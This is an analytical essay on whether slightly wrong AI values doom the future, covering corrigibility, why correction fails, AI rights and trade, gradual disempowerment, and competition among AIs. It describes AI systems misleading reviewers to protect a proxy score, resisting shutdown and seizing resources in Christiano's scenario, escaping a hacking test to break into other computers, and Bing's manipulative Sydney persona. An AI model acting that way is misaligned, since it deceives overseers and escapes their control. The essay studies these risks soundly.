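An AI system is much easier to correct if it doesn't resist. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people inspect it, change its goals or switch it off.

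Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their solution depends on the robot not hindering changes to its proxy. Their robot has no incentive to hinder them, because it pursues its current proxy without looking ahead to the next review. A system that did look ahead might have such an incentive. Left alone, the recommendation service would reach a proxy score of 14.1, but it would reach only 10 if people stopped it at the best moment for them. A system maximizing its score would therefore gain 4.1 by misleading its reviewers.

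In the discussion of Grace's challenge, Steve Byrnes argued that an AI that understood and respected people's wish to stay in control would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could still change course, even if AI had become powerful very quickly. Turner added that people would in effect keep steering the future through the AI. If so, a powerful but corrigible AI could produce a good future without contradicting Yudkowsky's original claim, because something with human values would still be shaping events.

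Carlsmith thinks nobody has given a good answer to how accurately an AI has to learn corrigibility. The question matters less for a weak system, because people can switch it off whether or not it cooperates, and can fix a flaw in its corrigibility like any other error. As a system becomes more powerful, people are less able to control it by force and have to rely more on its willingness to accept correction.

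### How correction fails

Correction can fail because the harm is hard to see, as when people watch only the recommendation service's revenue and engagement. Late information can be nearly as bad. People learn that value has fallen below its starting level only after 5.7 periods if the figures on diversity and well-being arrive two periods late, and by then 0.3 units of both remain.

A system may also influence the people who judge it. Even without any plan to deceive, a recommender that shows users simple, gratifying content could change what they say they want, and reviewers who rely on surveys would then find users satisfied. One participant in the 2019 discussion worried that an AI built to learn human values might push people toward simpler ones, which are easier to learn.

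Correcting a system does more harm when people depend on it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, using the off switch loses no value. Suppose instead that switching off the recommendation service loses 2 units of value, because users and advertisers have built their routines around it, and that nobody can redirect it. Switching it off after four periods leaves a value of 15.6, which is still better than the 14.1 people would have if it ran to the end. After about 4.9 periods, switching it off is no longer worthwhile, and even people who fully understood the damage would have reason to let it run.

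Correcting a system can't undo some kinds of damage. The damage in the recommendation example is always reversible, because a new proxy made up of diversity and well-being would make the robot rebuild both, even from zero. But no correction would bring back an extinct species. If a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of doing something irreversible, the chance that it does so within ten years is about 41%. People can reduce that chance only by acting beforehand, for instance by making the system ask permission or by denying it the means.

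### A slow version of the thesis

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe in which correction fails gradually. Its first part distinguishes what people can easily measure over short periods from what they actually want. Trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much less useful for helping him decide whether her election would lead to the kind of society he wants. Police can likewise reduce reported crime without preventing crime. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies, so it speeds up progress on measurable goals more than progress on what people actually want.

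For a while, people notice when a proxy has gone wrong, improve it and restrict the worst abuses. Christiano expects such correction to become too difficult as the systems grow more complex, until it too depends on trial and error guided by some easily measured target. For example, law enforcement might hide its failures and suppress complaints, which would look like an improvement to anyone who judged it by the number of complaints. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large-scale reform. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a time.

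This is a slow version of the fragility thesis. Machine learning provides the search strength, its widespread use provides the reach, and the gradual failure of correction makes the result permanent, so no single system has to seize power. But profit and reported crime are crude proxies, so the story doesn't show that slightly wrong goals would have the same effect. It also ends with human values as one fairly weak force among many, which might preserve much more value than a universe of paperclips would.

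The weakest step is the claim that people's ability to correct the systems must fall behind, because better AI could also help people measure things that are hard to measure now. Christiano partly answers this objection in the second part of the essay, on systems that seek influence. He argues that people would have to automate their oversight of such systems, and that the automated overseers could start to seek influence too. This is a reason to distrust automated oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight must fail.

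The second part also explains how successful correction can leave people unprepared. If they deal with small failures promptly, they may get no medium-sized warning before automated systems fail on a scale they can't recover from. In his later *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano imagines that society handles AI more competently than he expects but alignment is somewhat harder. The outcome is still worse than he expects.

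### How long a correction takes

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Restoring it took about a day, so the correction was complete about four days after the full release. It helped that OpenAI still had a working earlier version.

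Correcting a system would take longer if people first had to work out which system was responsible. Suppose a developer tests AI agents for hacking ability, and the agents escape the test and break into another company's computers. If the victim takes two days to notice the intrusion and five to trace it to the developer, and the developer takes another day to find and stop the agents, the agents can act for eight days. Finding and stopping them in an hour instead of a day would shorten that by less than a day. Restoring an earlier version of the model would not recover any data the agents had already passed on.

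Stopping a system can also be hard. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines an automated law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resisting shutdown once people detect its bad behaviour. He also imagines military leaders who give an order to their automated forces, and nothing happens. If the leaders' response depends on similar systems, it may fail in the same way.

Known cases such as the GPT-4o update may make correction look faster than it usually is, because they leave out failures that nobody has detected yet.

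Agents that can break into other companies' computers have considerable reach, but their power is much less permanent if people can still identify them, contain them and retrain the model. Calling them "moderately powerful" hides this difference. It is more informative to compare how long a system would need to do something irreversible with how long people would need to detect, trace and stop it. People might be able to stop a model in time in a chat service that can return to last week's version, but not in a poorly isolated test where the same model can act for days before anyone knows whose it is.

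## Does a balance among many systems protect what people value?

Even if people could not correct every AI system, the systems might keep one another in check, as rival companies, governments and individuals already do. A world in which many agents with different goals share power is called multipolar.

How well a balance among many systems would protect people depends on whether they are among the agents with power. They might keep some resources and some means of defending them, or they might keep nothing and have to hope that a balance among AIs with other goals happens to produce a world they would value.

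### What a small share is worth

Suppose people keep 1% of all resources, and AIs that care nothing for human values own the rest. If someone thinks that twice the resources would always allow twice as much good, they get 1% of the value they could have had. But suppose their value levels off early, following the formula

x / (x + 0.001)

where x is their share. They then get about 91%.

| Share of resources | Value if it grows in proportion | Value if it levels off early |
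|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% |

The same division of power can therefore be a near-total success by one person's standards and a near-total failure by another's. If the value someone sees in a larger share levels off early, they would much prefer a guaranteed 1% share to a 1% chance of ruling everything. If it grows in proportion to the share, they would be indifferent. Most of what people want for themselves and their families seems to level off, but value keeps growing on the view that each additional happy life adds as much as the last. Many people find some truth in both ways of valuing things.

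The calculation leaves out what the other owners do with their shares. A person who cares only about their own community loses nothing when a distant AI makes paperclips. But someone whose main concern is suffering would gain little from owning 1% if the AIs caused a lot of suffering in the other 99%. The calculation also holds only if nobody takes the share away.

### Law as a safeguard

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should rely on law to protect them, and worry much less about whether AIs share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. He expects they would look for one where they could prosper without fearing for their lives or property, and would pay little attention to how its inhabitants answer surveys about values.

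As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson would want them to be law-abiding and as capable as possible, because capable partners have more to offer. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be more like retirees moving abroad, with savings but few skills that anyone needs. If the law that kept peace among robots also protected people's property, those savings could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

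The argument depends on the law being the same for everyone. An AI that helped seize human property would weaken the rules that protect its own. AIs may also become obsolete, so they would have a reason to protect owners who can no longer compete. Similarly, societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people expect to be old one day.

One reader asked Hanson what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that markets have been fair only where something stopped powerful people from cheating. The law would therefore need an effective way to prevent power from centralizing. AIs might also agree on a law that protected every AI's property and nobody else's. Any AI may become obsolete, but none will become human, so this law would give them little reason to fear losing their own property.

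Hanson defends his position partly by comparing it with an ideal described by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those systems built, would always have benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says he thinks it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. Such contracts are probably easier to write than the proofs, but people would need them most when they had become too weak to enforce them.

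*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a writer who at first doubted Hanson's claim and then partly changed her mind, sets out when theft seems to pay:

value of the property − cost of stealing it > value of what the owner would produce with it

Suppose a plot of land is worth 100 to an AI, and its human owner produces 30 with it. The prospect of losing more than 70 is enough to deter the AI from taking the land. If the owner's work becomes worthless, the loss has to exceed 100. The less people can produce, the more their safety depends on how much an AI would lose by stealing from them.

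### How long would trade keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that peace could be the more profitable choice for both people and AIs. They propose giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Small contracts are enforceable, and each one leaves both sides slightly better off. Salib and Goldstein do not think a contract not to destroy each other would work, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

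In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A single trade earns each side only 3, but after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

The model ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth only 99.9% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth 3,000, and an attack is always worth more. Trading is better only if each trade is worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before. An AI that trades once a day could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades once a year would have to discount it by less than 0.06%.

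Peace also requires trust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their game, because neither side wants to be caught unprepared. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, a side should choose peace only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If it is worth 10,000, a 17% chance that the other will choose peace is enough.

There is evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But a powerful group can profit from theft even when its society as a whole has good reason to respect property, as happened in Portugal. The Inquisition there seized the wealth of Jewish merchants, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. This harmed the country, but the Inquisition used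 the seized assets to find more victims, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

For trade to continue, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that people can have something to sell without being better than AIs at anything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers if computer chips were scarce, because running a maintenance robot would take chips it could use to find primes.

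The argument fails if people also need the scarce resource. An AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself, because it would use less energy than a human worker. Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely, because many copies that coordinated easily might gain more from conflict than from trade.

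People might keep some work that no machine can take over. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls certain goods "human-intrinsic" because a human performer is part of what the customer is buying, as at a concert. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith is sceptical of similar claims about human priests and poets, noting that they seem to assume the customers are human and still have money. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs trained on human writing might themselves develop a taste for work done by humans, though they call this speculative.

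### How people could lose their share

People could become powerless without any AI breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. It argues that this dependence matters at least as much as deliberate steering, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

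In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AIs did the work, most of that income would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. States have often extended education and political rights because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got its tax revenue from AI companies and defended itself with machines would have less need to keep its citizens content.

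Harmful ideologies have also had a natural limit, because a movement that destroys its followers loses the people who spread it. AIs could keep spreading such an ideology after it had ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make these changes hard to resist. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Governments could intervene, but the companies that gained from automation would have more money to influence governments and public opinion. Making each AI do what its designers intend would not solve the problem, because the designers would be under the same pressure.

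They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich while AIs control a growing part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain basic necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who would gain little from more resources beyond a fairly low level. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share fell from 100% to 1%, they would have ten times as much as before. But the supply of land would not grow a thousandfold, and a 1% share of votes or soldiers might not be enough for people to keep their wealth.

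Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most of them do no paid work, yet many states support them generously. However, they can vote, they have working relatives, and almost everyone hopes to reach their age. These protections could outlast human employment for some time, so institutions might not drift as quickly as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But none of the protections is certain to last if machines supply a government's income and army.

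*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for what they leave out, and notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because a society losing jobs and political influence might become less able or willing to keep building more capable AI. A long interruption would give people time to change the rules, but it would not restore the influence they had already lost.

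### When only other agents balance one another

Suppose people have no power left and many AIs with different goals run the world. Carlsmith has asked whether someone should still expect the future to be nearly worthless if none of these AIs shares their exact values. Answering yes is the multipolar version of the fragility thesis. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, several might fill it with a mix of objects that is no better for people.

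Carlsmith considers two ways to support this conclusion. One is that sophisticated agents would bargain until they acted like a single agent with a combined goal, as Yudkowsky expects. The other is that they would divide the universe and each optimize its own part. Carlsmith thinks both predictions need more evidence. The two outcomes can also have very different consequences for people.

Suppose a good life needs friendship, variety and knowledge, and its value is the product of the shares of resources that go to each. Three AIs have each learned to value two of these goods, and each leaves out a different one. If they divide the universe equally, each creates lives that contain only the two goods it values, so every life is worth nothing to people.

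If the AIs bargain instead, they can agree to give each good a third of the resources in every life. Each AI scores a life by multiplying the amounts of the two goods it cares about. Without the agreement, each AI would control a third of the lives. Those lives would score 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25, by its measure and the rest would score zero, for an average of 0.083. Under the agreement, every life scores 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.111. All three AIs gain, and people get the best lives possible even though no AI has human values.

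This result depends on the AIs' values leaving out different things. If all three leave out variety, every life will lack it, whether the AIs bargain or divide the universe. Bargaining also doesn't help if none of the AIs values anything people care about. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would agree to make only paperclips and staples. Whether many imperfect AIs are better than one therefore depends on how much each gets right and whether they make the same mistakes.

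Many people feel that a balance of power should make the future less fragile even if no agent promotes their values. Carlsmith looks for reasons to believe this and finds none of them complete. With more agents, it is more likely that at least one has the right values, but this is probably still unlikely if the values must be exactly right.

Rivals might also stop each AI from reaching the extremes where its goal and human values diverge. Carlsmith had trouble finding a good example, and he noted that an AI would still get as much as it could from its remaining options. The earlier example with a proxy x and a true goal x − x³/1,000 shows one way this might work. A single AI that can push x to 40 produces a true value of −24. Four AIs that can each push x only to 10, in separate places, produce 9 each, or 36 in total. Dividing power helps in this way if the harm comes from what an agent can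 do with a large concentration of it. If every acre covered in paperclips is worthless, dividing the land among more AIs doesn't help.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the idea that agents who constantly have to deal with one another, as species do in an ecosystem, create something healthier than a set of private domains, and he thinks it deserves more study. But nobody has explained why the result should be good by the standards of someone who has no influence over it.

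### Shared flaws

AIs from different developers may well make the same mistakes, since many of them learn from similar text and similar human judgements. Suppose each of ten systems has a 10% chance of lacking a particular important value. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten lack it is one in ten billion. If half of each system's risk comes from a cause they all share, the chance is at least 5%, no matter how many systems are added.

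Kulveit and colleagues describe an early example of a flaw that spread between models. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a personality called Sydney, which was emotionally volatile and could be manipulative or hostile. Users published their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting.

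The harm from Sydney was small, developers now usually modify their products to prevent the behaviour, and one example is weak evidence of how often models share more serious flaws. The earlier experiments on learned judges are further evidence of shared flaws, since a trick that fooled the judge used in training also fooled other judges.

Shared training can also help. If it gives most AIs roughly human concepts of honesty and kindness, their agreements will tend to include both. But if all the AIs lacked some value, none would defend it in any negotiation, and AIs that watched one another for errors would all fail to notice it was missing.

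### When competition rewards the wrong values

In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith considers the danger that human values might not survive competition with other values, even if developers could give AIs exactly the values they wanted. He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard does not do the guarding, but the parent's love for the children determines what the guard protects. People could likewise stop working while AIs continued to act on human values.

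He separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both sides waste resources and would prefer to stop, so an enforceable agreement can help. The second is that some values may have an advantage over others, and those who hold the advantaged values have no reason to give it up.

The strategy-stealing assumption, named after a phrase from Paul Christiano, implies that good values need not be a disadvantage in competition. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and investments return 20% a year. One group reinvests everything, while the other spends a quarter of its returns on things it values. After a century, the second group owns only about 1.4% of the total. It could have avoided this by copying its rival and postponing its spending until the competition was over. Similarly, an agent that wants human flourishing and one that wants paperclips could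 behave identically until the competition ends, then use their resources for different things.

Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false. His main example is what he calls locust-like values, which favour consuming resources and expanding as fast as possible for their own sake. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even just making paperclips, would not do this. Suppose two groups set out together, one is always 1% faster, and whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it. The slower group then gets nothing. It cannot negotiate a slower pace with the locusts, because they do not want to slow down.

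Good values could have other disadvantages. People who refuse to lie or cause suffering rule out some effective strategies, and those who care about fragile human bodies have to protect them. Agents that stop to reflect may lose to those that don't, even if the hasty ones make mistakes by their own standards.

This argument differs from the original fragility thesis, which is about slightly wrong versions of human values rather than locust-like ones. However, competition can produce a similar result without any agent intending it. Agents that sacrifice other things for growth become more common, so growth serves as the proxy that gets optimized. Agents may also start out wanting power as a means and come to want it for itself.

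Carlsmith leaves open that the result could have some value. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and overcome rivals, and any mind that sophisticated might be conscious. Ongoing competition could also produce variety rather than endless copies of one thing. He compares such a future to nature, which some people admire and others consider full of suffering.

One commenter objects that galaxies are probably easier to defend than to conquer. He puts the probability at about 80% and concludes that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the expected value. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about how wars in space would go. Even if the commenter's estimate is right, the 20% is mostly a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything. The commenter agrees that serious precautions would be necessary until the answer was known.

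The obvious precaution is to ban creating agents with such values, or to limit how fast anyone can expand or arm themselves. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening. An authority strong enough to suppress every dangerous competitor could become a tyranny, or prevent people from learning and changing. It would also bring back the original problem of fragility, because its mistakes could become permanent.

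### How narrow is the target?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse, that a balance of power could prevent a catastrophe and still leave the future far worse than it might have been. They compare reaching a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close, if they navigate well, or if they can send several boats and only some need to arrive.

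They compare futures with the best feasible one, which they define as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well we can expect things to go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly great one has at least 50%. They argue that futures this good are a small target, and that people are unlikely to reach one without trying.

One consideration they examine is that value may be the product of several factors. Suppose it depends on ten factors, and a society achieves 80% of the best possible result on each. The society gets 80% of the possible value if value is the average of the factors, but only about 11% if it is their product. Even at 11%, its citizens might consider their world wonderful and never notice what they had missed. This kind of fragility is milder than Yudkowsky's, because a future can fall far short of the best one without being bad.

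MacAskill gives an example in which the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% and a future without catastrophe would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the expected value of the future by 2% of the best future's value, since the chance of a future worth 10% would rise from 80% to 100%. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every future without catastrophe as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much.

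The comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure. Someone for whom value levels off early might consider the typical surviving future 90% as good as the best. In that case, removing the risk of catastrophe would add 18 percentage points, and perfecting the surviving futures only 8. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving the long-run future as the strongest argument against his approach, and he worries that such abstract reasoning could mislead people.

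Trade between people with different values might lead to a near-best future even if only a few of them wanted the right things. Suppose a minority with 1% of all resources values every additional unit equally, while the majority gets nearly everything it wants from resources close to Earth. The majority could sell the distant galaxies for little in return, and both groups would get almost all the value they could have had. If both groups value every unit equally, and neither has any use for what the other wants, they can't make such a trade and the minority keeps its 1%. But if they can create things that each group considers 90% as good as its ideal, both can get 90% of the value they could have had.

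Trade helps most when people want different resources or can enjoy the same things. It does little for two groups that want to use every galaxy in incompatible ways, and this is the most alarming case if the fragility thesis is true.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss how an agent might threaten to create something that others hate, such as suffering, to get resources from them. Giving in would transfer those resources without creating anything good, and refusing might lead the agent to carry out the threat. A world where agents bargain freely could then be worse than one where they leave one another alone.

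MacAskill recommends that society aim for viatopia instead of choosing a final destination now. Viatopia is his term for a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible. Sharing power would help keep any one mistaken view from becoming permanent while people worked out what they wanted. But if agents with locust-like values could expand during that time, they might use up the options others were trying to keep open. Viatopia could therefore require some of the control that Carlsmith finds frightening.
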